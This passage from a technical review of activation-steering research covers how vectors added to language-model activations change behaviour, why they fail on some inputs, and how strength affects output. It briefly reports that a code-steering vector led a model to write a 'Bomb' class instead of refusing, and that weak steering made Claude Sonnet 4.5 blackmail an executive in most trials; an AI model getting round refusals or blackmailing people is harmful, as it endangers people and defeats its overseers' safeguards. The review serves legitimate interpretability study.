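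Another possibility is that the vector carries an abstract signal for "correct answer". To test this, Shih and colleagues assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Let g₀ be the change in the model's preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same change when label 1 is correct. Then

S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S is the part of the effect that follows the correct answer, and T is the part that stays with one label regardless of what the label means. A pure "correct answer" signal might have g₀ = 1 and g₁ = −1, giving S = 1 and T = 0. The measured S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so this part of the effect pointed away from the correct label. T was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. Excluding the cases they got wrong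 made S more negative.

Adding the vector also did not create a lasting task state early on. When the researchers subtracted it again at a later layer, the task-specific effect disappeared in all 14 cases they tried, unless they waited until at least layer 18 in Llama or layer 22 in Qwen.

### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for code

A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048-dimensional activations, found roughly 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that made the model write code. If a concept has one direction, vectors that steer towards it should point roughly the same way. The researcher began with a vector of length 7 that made the model write Python when added at layer 8. Asked how to build a bomb, the model wrote a Python class called "Bomb" instead of refusing. The researcher then used an optimiser to find a vector that had the same effect on layer 16 but was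 perpendicular to the first, then another perpendicular to both, and so on.

The new vectors were much longer than the original, with lengths of around 20. When the researcher shortened some of them to length 7, the model refused as usual.

One possible explanation is that the model represents a common concept like code in many redundant directions and uses whichever interferes least with the rest of the activation. This predicts more vectors for common concepts than for rare ones, and the first measurements seemed to fit. But the researcher then read more of the outputs and found about 800 vectors for rarer behaviours too, such as answering as an alien species. The researcher also doubted that 800 copies of anything would be necessary.

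The vectors might instead exploit quirks of the network that natural activations never reach. Their length supports this explanation, but they also worked on prompts that were not used to optimise them. The researcher also objected that quirks should not be more numerous for some concepts than for others, but the corrected counts undermined that objection too.

Commenters on the experiment proposed a third explanation, in which there is one true direction for code and every successful vector has a small component along it. One of them first suggested that each vector could have a cosine of about 0.3 with the true direction and still leave room for a huge number of perpendicular vectors. Another commenter showed that this was wrong. The squared cosines between a fixed direction and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. With cosines of 0.3, only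 11 vectors fit. For 800 vectors with equal cosines, the limit is

1/√800 ≈ 0.035

A vector of length 20 with this cosine has a component of 0.7 along the true direction. The original vector, with length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to match it, so the explanation fits the difference in length. But a random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.022 with the true direction. If only the component along the true direction mattered, about one in twenty random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code, which would be easy to check.

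The researcher also tested averages of the vectors. The average of the first 20 produced a refusal, but a commenter pointed out that the average of n perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √n, so this one had a length of only about 4.5. When the researcher scaled the averages back up, they produced code. The vectors therefore do combine, but this only partly supports the idea of a single direction. Averaging preserves the component along a shared direction, so the short average should have worked too. The rest of each vector must also matter, perhaps through a nonlinear effect in later layers.

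### Storing order as size

A network can also use information that no linear probe can read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied small recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps its memory in a single vector. The networks had to read up to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of 30, then repeat them in order.

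The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of dimensions. If so, swapping those dimensions between two sequences should swap the symbols at that position. The swap worked every time in networks with 1,024 units and never in networks with 64, although the small networks repeated 97% of sequences correctly.

The small networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and marked its position by size. In simplified form, the memory for the sequence b, d, a might be

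h = 1·b + 0.1·d + 0.01·a

The largest term determines the first output, b. The network then receives b as its next input and can subtract it, which leaves d as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. When they changed a symbol by adding the difference between two symbol vectors, scaled for the position, the edit worked in 87% of cases. This result disproves the strong claim that neural networks represent everything linearly.

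The onion edit also worked in 94% of cases in the largest networks, even though those networks kept each position in separate dimensions. The researchers think an edit designed for onions can imitate the way these networks store symbols. Edits based on two different accounts of the representation therefore worked on the same network, so a high success rate could not show which account was right.

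Onion representations may be rare in language models. They suit a task that requires recalling every item in order, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for them in transformers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that there was still no known example of a nonlinear representation with a causal role in a pretrained large language model. It classed the circular representations of days and months as linear.

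### When a flexible mapping fits anything

Allowing for nonlinear representations creates another problem. Researchers often use causal abstraction to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. They pick an intermediate step in the algorithm and look for the part of the activation that holds its result. Then they swap that part between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes the way the algorithm's would. To find the right part, they train a reversible mapping that converts the activation into new coordinates. They then swap some of those coordinates between the inputs and convert back.

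The mapping from activations to coordinates is usually linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, some activation exists for each possible output. The mapping can then act as a lookup table that identifies the inputs the swapped coordinates came from and returns an activation that gives the predicted answer.

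They also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. In one task, two people find something, one of them gives it away, and the model has to name the recipient. Flexible mappings matched the proposed algorithm perfectly even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear mappings came close only in fully trained models. However, the flexible mappings failed when the test sentences contained new names, so Sutter and colleagues suggest checking whether a mapping generalises.

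A researcher who can bend the coordinates freely can make almost any account succeed, which is a serious objection to the view that interventions must follow curves. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that fitting a curve to natural activations limits this freedom. They fixed their weekday curve before intervening, so they could not reshape it to produce the outputs they wanted. Their reverse "pullback" search also recovered much of the same curve from the outputs. They claim only that the constraint helps to rule out empty solutions, which seems right.

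Even a linear mapping can produce a misleading result, because it can combine two unrelated directions. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose its value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Suppose also that a separate direction makes the next verb singular when its value is negative and plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so let this value be −1 for both. The activations along the two directions are then (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman". Now replace the "man" sentence's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the "woman" sentence's component. The result is (0, 1), so the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

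The same thing happened in real models. In Pythia 1B, the researchers trained a linear mapping that made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a more plausible feature, for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Swapping it from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind usually worked. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model adds without the feature.

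An edit like this can move an activation into a region that the model's activations naturally occupy, but only for other inputs. Checking that the edited activation looks natural would therefore not detect the problem. Sutter and colleagues suspect that ordinary steering has the same weakness, since a direction that a probe learned for one concept might steer an unrelated output.

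## Why steering vectors fail on some concepts and inputs

A steering vector can strengthen a behaviour on average while weakening it on many individual inputs. Early studies mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to analyse how the effect varied between inputs. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

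### When the effect reverses

The researchers applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, attitudes and behaviours such as sycophancy. For every question, they compared the logits of the two answers, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

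The metric m is the log-odds of the answer that matches the behaviour against the other answer. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to measurements of m at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the matching answer less likely.

The slopes varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in some datasets they formed two clusters, one of them with negative slopes. Bigelow and colleagues propose that each unit of steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which would give every question about a behaviour the same slope. Their rule therefore describes averages better than single answers. A negative slope does not always change the answer, because if steering lowers m from 3 to 2.5, the answer that matches the behaviour is still more likely.

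Part of the variation came from the answer labels. The researchers put the matching answer under A and B equally often when they built the vectors, so the labels' effect should have averaged out. But the vector for corrigibility worked better when the matching answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was usually easier.

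A bias like this can produce reversals by itself. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the matching answer by 1 and the log-odds of B by 2. The log-odds of the matching answer then rise by 3 when it is B and fall by 1 when it is A. The average change is +1, so the vector seems to work, but it moves half of the inputs the wrong way. Label biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

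Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The two models differ in size, design and training data, so Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. They also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steerability under these prompts correlated with steerability under the original prompts (0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen). The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because developers often want steering to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

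### Agreement and separation

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs in the training activations that a vector would fail, using 36 similar datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. At a multiplier of 1, steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. The researchers tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was consistently best. Vectors built from the same questions but different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. They did not always succeed on the same inputs, though. Braun's master's thesis, a longer account of the work, reports that the effects of some pairs of vectors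 were negatively correlated across inputs. On some inputs where one vector for a behaviour fails, another must therefore work.

One sign that a steering vector might fail was that the activation differences averaged to make it pointed in different directions, because such differences partly cancel. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which is almost as long as either of them. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same length as the first two but average to (1, 0), which is less than a third as long as either.

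In the thesis, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If a behaviour's differences have roughly equal lengths, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio. So a typical difference pointed about 60 degrees away from the steering vector even for the most steerable behaviours, and more than 75 degrees away for the least steerable.

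Datasets whose individual differences agreed more in direction had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Vector length may explain some of the relationship with effect size. The individual differences had similar lengths across datasets, so disagreement mainly made the steering vector shorter, and a shorter vector changes the activations less at the same multiplier. But shortening a vector that points in the right direction should shrink its effect, not reverse it, so length cannot easily explain the reversals.

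The other sign was overlap between the two classes. Braun and colleagues projected the activations for matching and non-matching answers onto the steering direction and compared the distance between the class averages with the spread within each class:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. Suppose the averages are 2 apart and each class follows a bell curve. If both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4, and a cut-off halfway between the averages misclassifies about 2% of examples. If they are 2, d′ is 1 and the error rises to 31%. Higher d′ was also associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

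Both measures are available before any steering, so they are useful warnings. But the evidence is only correlational, as Braun acknowledges, and it comes from one model, one layer and multiple-choice questions. It also doesn't establish the cause. Examples might disagree because no single direction represents the behaviour, or because the researcher measured a good direction badly or in the wrong place.

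### The cost of finding an operating point

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful direction for rank-1 steering, which adds a single vector, usually exists but can take a lot of searching to find. Many studies use one layer for every concept, so a failure may only show that the concept needed a different layer. This criticism applies less to Tan and colleagues, who searched all the layers first and found that the best one hardly changed between datasets. The best layer may vary more when the model writes a whole reply instead of choosing a lettered answer.

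The researchers steered open-ended replies from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B towards 20 concepts, from general styles such as hedging to narrow obsessions such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences at every layer.

They define the alignment of a layer as the average cosine between all pairs of these differences, measured at the last token of the prompt. They computed the steering vector from activations averaged over the reply, because such vectors worked better. Steering tended to work well at layers with high alignment, and these layers differed between concepts.

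Alignment could therefore shorten the search. In each trial, the researchers generated 100 replies at a chosen layer and strength, and had another model rate them from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence. The score was the average of the two ratings. An optimiser used the results of earlier trials to choose the next layer and strength. It needed an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of its best score when it could search every layer, and 8.2 trials, or 39.8% fewer, when restricted to the 15 layers with the highest alignment. The restriction changed the best score by only 0.16 points on average.

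The shortcut lowered the score by more than a point in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, and by as much as 10.8 points. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, alignment was highest in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25. In cases like this, alignment at the end of the prompt was only weakly related to alignment during the reply. Adding the layers with the highest alignment during the reply reduced the number of combinations that lost more than a point from eight to four.

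These results show that a search can take much less compute, but they are weaker evidence that it will succeed. Half of the score is coherence, so a fluent reply that doesn't express the concept at all can score 50. In Gemma 3 27B, the best score for every concept was at least 74. But for "evil", defined as malice towards people, the best scores were 59.9 in Llama 3.3 70B and 55.3 in Gemma 2 2B, not far above the score without steering.

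### Granularity

To explain why some concepts remained difficult, Robertson and colleagues separated two kinds of disagreement. Different instructions might produce different directions for the same question, which better instructions could fix. Or the instructions might agree on each question while the direction changed from one question to the next, which would force any single vector to compromise. They measured this second kind with a ratio they call granularity:

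G = γ / A

Here A is the alignment, and γ is the average cosine between differences from the same question but different instructions. If γ is 0.6 and A is 0.5, the granularity is 1.2, so the differences agree more within a question than overall. The researchers averaged this ratio over all layers.

Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores, with a correlation of −0.46 over the 60 combinations of model and concept. They also took longer to search, with a correlation of 0.44. The relationship with best scores also holds within each model, where the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is between about −0.4 and −0.5, so it is not merely a result of pooling different models. But granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in best scores.

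In this measure, pairs from the same question always use different instructions, while some pairs from different questions share an instruction. If an instruction's wording strongly affects the direction, granularity can therefore fall below 1, as it did for many concepts. Its highest value was only 1.3.

A separate analysis attributed 42% of the variation in direction to the question, 16% to the instructions and 42% to particular combinations of the two. Random noise alone would account for about 20% being attributed to the question, because there were 100 questions and only five pairs of instructions. The effect of the question is therefore probably real but smaller than 42%.

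Some problems were easy to fix. In Gemma 3 27B, a few very long differences dominated some of the averages. Scaling every difference to the same length before averaging helped with 12 of the 20 concepts and raised the best score for the Golden Gate Bridge by 6.5 points. Variation between questions was harder to fix. On eight concepts, giving less weight to inconsistent instructions barely changed the vector, and dropping the worst pair of instructions lowered the score by 0.7 points on average. The researchers emphasise the effort of searching, but their results suggest that there is also a limit to how well a single vector can work, and that this limit is lower for some concepts than for others.

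### Alignment with the model's output

Billa instead proposes that a steering vector works at a layer where the concept already lines up with the step that turns the final activation into word scores. Billa tests for this with the logit lens, which applies that step to the activations in a middle layer. If the highest-scoring token after "Paris is the capital of" is "France", the middle layer already holds the answer in a form that the output step can use.

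The Linear Accessibility Profile records three numbers for each layer. The first, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the correct answer. The second is the probe gap, A_mlp − A_lin, where A_mlp is the share correct after a small trained neural network has adjusted the activation. The third measures how strongly later layers amplify a small random push. A_lin matters most, and with A_mlp it defines three regimes:

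- When A_mlp is low, the layer does not yet represent the answer, and Billa expects no steering method to work.
- When A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the layer contains the information in a form that the output step cannot read, and adding a difference in means fails.
- When A_lin is high, adding a difference in means works.

In one demonstration, Billa tried to change answers from London to Paris in Gemma 2 2B. Steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method at layer 13, the middle of the model, left the text unchanged. A_lin was 0.20 at layer 22 and zero at layer 13. OLMo 2 1B showed the same contrast between a late layer and the middle one.

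The reasoning behind the profile is simple. If C is the output step, h the activation and d the steering vector, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so steering should raise the target word if C(d) gives that word a high score. This ignores whatever the layers between the intervention and the output do, so it is most accurate near the end of the model.

Billa tested the profile on pairs of opposing answers in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The highest A_lin in any layer predicted the largest increase in the target word's probability, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. The results for Gemma 2 2B include some exceptions:

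| Pair of answers | Highest A_lin | Largest increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| plant / animal | 0.49 | 0.038 |
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.38 | 0.167 |
| even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| solid / liquid | 0.21 | 0.146 |
| big / small | 0.07 | 0.024 |
| ancient / modern | 0.00 | 0.000 |

When Billa applied the output step to the steering vector for "even" and "odd", it ranked more than 13,000 other tokens above the target. The model could often give the right answer, but the vector did not point towards that answer.

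The high correlations depend partly on concepts that the models could hardly answer, for which both numbers are near zero. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B but stayed above 0.8 in the other three models. Across five less uniform tasks, including arithmetic and geography, it was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The profile therefore seems good at identifying hopeless cases but less reliable at ranking the rest, at least in some models.

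Billa also trained linear probes to identify the target answer on those five tasks. The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect. Billa concludes that a good probe score does not predict successful steering. This fits Shih and colleagues' finding that a model can fail to use a bit that can be read perfectly, but the probe scores may mean little. In the sequence-continuation task, only 10 of the 433 prompts had the target answer, so a probe that always answered "no" would have been right 98% of the time.

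The middle regime is also uncertain because the small network might have learned for itself that Thursday follows Wednesday, rather than finding an answer that the model had already computed. It could identify the next item in a sequence at layer 1, which was 18 layers before the logit lens reached 10%.

### Overlapping concepts

In their cylindrical representation hypothesis, Gao and colleagues use the overlap between concept directions to explain why the same steering vector works on one input and fails on another.

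For a given input, r represents the model's normal answer and r_c represents a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. The difference v_d = r_c − r is the ideal steering direction for that input, called its axis. Under the hypothesis, v_d is a sum of contributions from many concepts. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts must cancel because v_d itself lies along the axis.

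Suppose that, in two dimensions, the target concept contributes (3, 1) and another concept contributes (1, −1), so the axis is their sum, (4, 0). The steering vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) make the same angle with this axis, but the first leans towards the target concept and the second towards the other one. According to the hypothesis, the first should bring out the target concept at a lower steering strength. The second might work better for another input with a different mixture of concepts.

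Real representations have far more dimensions, so the researchers summarise the perpendicular parts with a plane. One direction in the plane comes from the target concept, and the other is the main direction of the remaining concepts. The cylinder is named for the axis and the plane around it. A steering vector's angle within the plane determines which sector it falls in. In a sensitive sector, the target's contribution outweighs the others and the concept appears early. In other sectors, competing concepts delay or suppress it.

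Provably, no method can reliably identify the sector from the axis and the steering vector alone. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures can produce the same axis. For example, equal amounts of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane cancel out, so adding them changes the mixture but not the sum. The sum therefore does not reveal whether the steering vector leans towards the target or towards its competitors.

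The proof rules out only a prediction from those two vectors, so other measurements might still work. It also allows any mixture of concepts. If only a few concepts are active at once, the mixture may be recoverable, as it was in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on sparse features.

The main experiments used 100 concepts and two models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. In one experiment, the researchers gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each input's axis. The concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. This suggests that the perpendicular part affects the output, helping on average but reducing coherence.

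In another experiment, they recorded the strength at which each input first expressed the concept. If the axis determined the sector, inputs with similar axes should have needed similar strengths. The correlation between the similarity of two axes and the difference in strength was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. The hypothesis predicts this result, but an unmeasured influence on the outcome, or enough noise in the measurements, could also hide a relationship.

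They also mapped the region around individual inputs. For each input, they optimised steering vectors of 20 different lengths to make the model produce a chosen sentence, and used the main directions among these vectors as the axis and plane. Some angles in the plane made the sentence more likely and others less likely, and these regions stayed in roughly the same place as they steered further along the axis. This is more direct evidence for sectors, although they describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that they cannot verify directly.

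### Where the explanations conflict

Billa and Robertson et al. disagree about which layers to steer. In every transformer that Billa examined, A_lin was zero through roughly the first 70% to 80% of the layers. But in Gemma 3 27B, which has just over 60 layers, the best layer for 16 of Robertson et al.'s 20 concepts was between 28 and 34, near the middle. Based on Billa's profile, one would normally avoid steering there.

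The type of target probably explains much of this. Billa measured the probability of one word, which a vector can raise directly near the end of the model. Humour or hedging affects the whole reply, and later layers can turn a general shift towards either into suitable words. In the tool-calling experiments of Wu, Wang and colleagues, middle-layer vectors still worked without the parts that aligned with the output, so this alignment is not always necessary. In the word-prediction experiments, Billa also added each vector without scaling it up, so larger vectors might have worked in the middle layers.

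Researchers also disagree about how much a better search for the layer and strength would help. Robertson and colleagues averaged their scores over 100 questions, so a vector could score well by working strongly on most questions even if it failed on the rest. Gao and colleagues expect such failures to continue even at the best layer and strength. One test would be to find the best settings for each behaviour, then count the inputs on which steering still has the opposite of the intended effect. If there were almost none, the difficulty of finding good settings would explain most of the unreliability. If about a third of inputs were still reversed, overlap between concepts or biases like those in the answer labels would be more plausible explanations.

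The explanations are otherwise compatible. Robertson found that the direction changes with the question, as one would expect if every input had its own axis. The near-zero correlation for individual inputs does not contradict Braun and colleagues, who compared whole datasets. Gao and colleagues suggest that when the training differences agree, the average vector is more likely to lie close to a new input's axis, which helps overall but leaves the sector unknown. They are more doubtful about class separation, which reflects only distance along the axis, and they cite *What Can We Actually Steer?* as finding that class separation did not reliably predict success.

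None of these explanations requires curved representations. Braun suggests that unreliable behaviours may have nonlinear representations that one vector cannot approximate, but does not test for them in the thesis. Fixed, straight directions can produce the same disagreement. If two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), one pair of examples might differ by (3, 1) and another by (1, 3) because the pairs mix the two concepts in different proportions. Billa describes concepts in the middle regime as nonlinearly encoded, but a low A_lin shows only that one linear map, the output step, cannot decode them.

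A curve would also make the examples' directions disagree. Weekdays lie on a circle, for instance, so the direction of a three-day step turns steadily with the starting day. In a mixture, the direction depends instead on which other concepts differ between the two examples. Both can produce a low average cosine, so researchers would have to check whether the direction changes in an orderly way along the concept before attributing the disagreement to curvature.

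## How hard a model can be pushed: angle, length and side effects

Any steering vector will ruin a model's text if the multiplier is large enough. The relative strength η measures the size of the push, but the push both turns the activation towards the steering direction and changes its length.

Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. If the steering vector is exactly perpendicular to the activation, the two form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the steered activation is the long side. Steering then turns the activation by an angle whose tangent is η, the ratio of the steering vector's length to the activation's, and multiplies the activation's length by √(1 + η²).

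| Relative strength η | Angle turned | Growth in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 times |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 times |
| 2 | 63° | 2.24 times |

Weak steering therefore changes an activation's direction much more than its length. At a relative strength of 0.05, an activation perpendicular to the steering vector turns by about 3 degrees and grows by about 0.1%. That strength was enough to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmail an executive in most trials.

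How much steering turns and lengthens an activation also depends on the activation's initial angle to the steering direction, so a single multiplier can affect different tokens differently. At η = 1, an activation that starts 60 degrees from the steering direction turns by 30 degrees and becomes 1.73 times as long. One that starts 120 degrees away turns by 60 degrees and keeps its length.

### Rotating instead of adding

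Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that the effect of steering should depend only on how far it turns an activation. Most current models normalise an activation before each part of a layer uses it, dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, so doubling the activation's length doesn't change that part's input. Vu and Nguyen therefore rotate activations within a fixed plane that contains the steering direction. They set the strength as an angle, which needs no adjustment as activations get longer in later layers.

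In *Spherical Steering*, You, Deng and Chen (2026) also rotate activations, taking the shortest arc towards the target direction. They are concerned that adding a vector changes activation lengths and may damage open-ended text. *Selective Steering* (2026) argues that Vu and Nguyen's method does not keep the length fixed, because of how it projects activations onto the plane. Its own method rotates activations only in layers where the average activations with and without the behaviour fall on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction.

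Activation length still matters despite normalisation, because each layer takes a normalised copy as input but adds its output to the original activation in the residual stream. The same output therefore turns a long activation less than a short one.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of angle and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They studied truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, using two datasets for sentiment. They first trained linear probes on whole activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the length alone. Scaling changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. Probes trained on the length alone were 45% to 58% accurate, close to guessing. So for these concepts, the information that linear probes can detect is in the direction.

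They then steered at three-quarters of each model's depth, using a formula with separate settings for angle and length:

h′ = β‖h‖ [γs + √(1 − γ²) u]

Here s is the steering vector and u is the part of the activation perpendicular to it, both scaled to length 1. γ is the cosine between the steered activation and the steering vector, and β multiplies the activation's length. With β = 1, the formula only rotates the activation. The table shows averages over the models and datasets. Perplexity is given as a multiple of its unsteered value, and the change in the target behaviour is in percentage points.

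| Cosine γ | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 1.2 times the length | Behaviour, same length | Behaviour, 1.2 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

Keeping the length fixed was slightly better at the smallest γ and much worse at the largest. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept while the length controls stability. But at γ = 0.7 the model is unusable either way, since even the better setting multiplies perplexity by more than 80. At γ = 0.3, where the text is still tolerable, the length made almost no difference. The angle matters far more in practice. Raising γ from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the behaviour score by about one point and multiplied perplexity by about four.

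If an activation starts perpendicular to the steering vector, turning it 17, 30 or 44 degrees toward that vector gives a cosine of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 between them. Plain addition would produce the same turns by adding a vector 0.31, 0.58 or 0.98 times as long as the activation. The 70-billion-parameter model was more sensitive than average to the larger turns. Its perplexity rose 19-fold at a cosine of 0.5 when the activation's length was held fixed.

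Aparin and Gaintseva also compared rotation with a version of addition that scales the steering vector separately for each token so that every token reaches the same cosine. The resulting activations differ from the rotated ones only in length. At high strengths, addition left perplexity much lower than rotation did and usually preserved more accuracy on MMLU. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less room for everything else the model needs to represent. It may also be that later layers respond badly to the unusual input, and that their outputs can't turn a longer activation as far. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

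Shrinking activations back to their original length after ordinary steering changed little, so the change in length cannot fully explain the damage. At high strengths, rotating every token's activation by the same angle was much more damaging than adding a fixed vector and then restoring the length, although both methods keep the length fixed. The methods differ in how far they turn each token's activation. In Llama and Qwen, the first token of a prompt can have an exceptionally long activation, which a fixed vector hardly turns but a rotation turns as far as any other. This may account for some of the damage.

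Changing the rest of the activation also raises perplexity. In another test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the activation's length and its cosine with the steering vector constant but turned the remaining part by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by about a further 22%. The increase was largest when they turned it towards the directions along which activations naturally vary most.

### Why more strength eventually means fewer words

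*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains the breakdown by calculating how steering changes each token's probability in a very simple model. The vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, such as lower-case and upper-case letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after one from another concept. The network consists of one activation h for each context and a matrix W that converts activations into token scores, and it has learned the training probabilities perfectly.

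The steering vector v is a difference in means. Since W is linear, adding αv to an activation adds α times the difference in average scores between contexts with the target concept and contexts without it. A score is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, so the difference for token z is

M(z) = average log p(z | contexts with the concept) − average log p(z | contexts without it)

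apart from another shared constant, which cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) and rescales the results to sum to 1:

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′)), summed over all tokens z′

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M the token's log-odds, although it compares two kinds of context instead of an event and its opposite. M is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept and zero or negative for the rest.

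Differentiating with respect to α shows what happens as the strength grows:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) [M(z) − M̄(α)]

M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its M is above this average and loses it once its M is below. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising. It exceeds the M of one token after another, so most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall. The average never exceeds the highest M, so the probability of the token with that M keeps rising towards 1.

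In an example vocabulary of three words, "ecstatic" has M = 2, "happy" has M = 1 and "table" has M = 0. Before steering, their probabilities are 1%, 9% and 90%.

| α | ecstatic | happy | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 26.8% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 93.9% | 5.7% | 0.4% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at about 32% when the steering strength α is 2.25. At α = 5 the model would produce little except "ecstatic". The target concept grows stronger as α increases, but beyond some point the gain comes from repeating its most typical word. A useful α is large enough to favour the concept's words but small enough that a few of them don't displace the others.

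The formula also agrees with earlier results about moderate strengths. The log ratio of any two tokens' probabilities changes at a constant rate as the strength increases, as in Park and colleagues' equation for the final activation. The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, like the one Bigelow and colleagues measured for personas.

For the model's overall loss (its average error in predicting text), the first effect of a small push is

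change in loss ≈ ½ α² × average variance of M

The increase in loss has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, and the slope at a minimum is zero. Halving the steering strength α therefore halves the change in the log ratios but cuts the increase in loss to a quarter.

### What carries over to real models

In a real transformer, a huge multiplier does not usually leave a single surviving word. Each layer normalises its input, so its output stays within bounds however large α becomes, while αv goes on growing in the residual stream. The last normalisation then removes the length and keeps the direction, which is almost entirely that of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the token scores approach

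W · Norm(v)

where Norm is the model's final normalisation. The prompt no longer appears in this expression, so the model gives the same probabilities whatever the user asked. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, where the prompt stopped mattering under strong steering. In terms of angle, the activation has turned all the way to the steering direction and nothing else is left.

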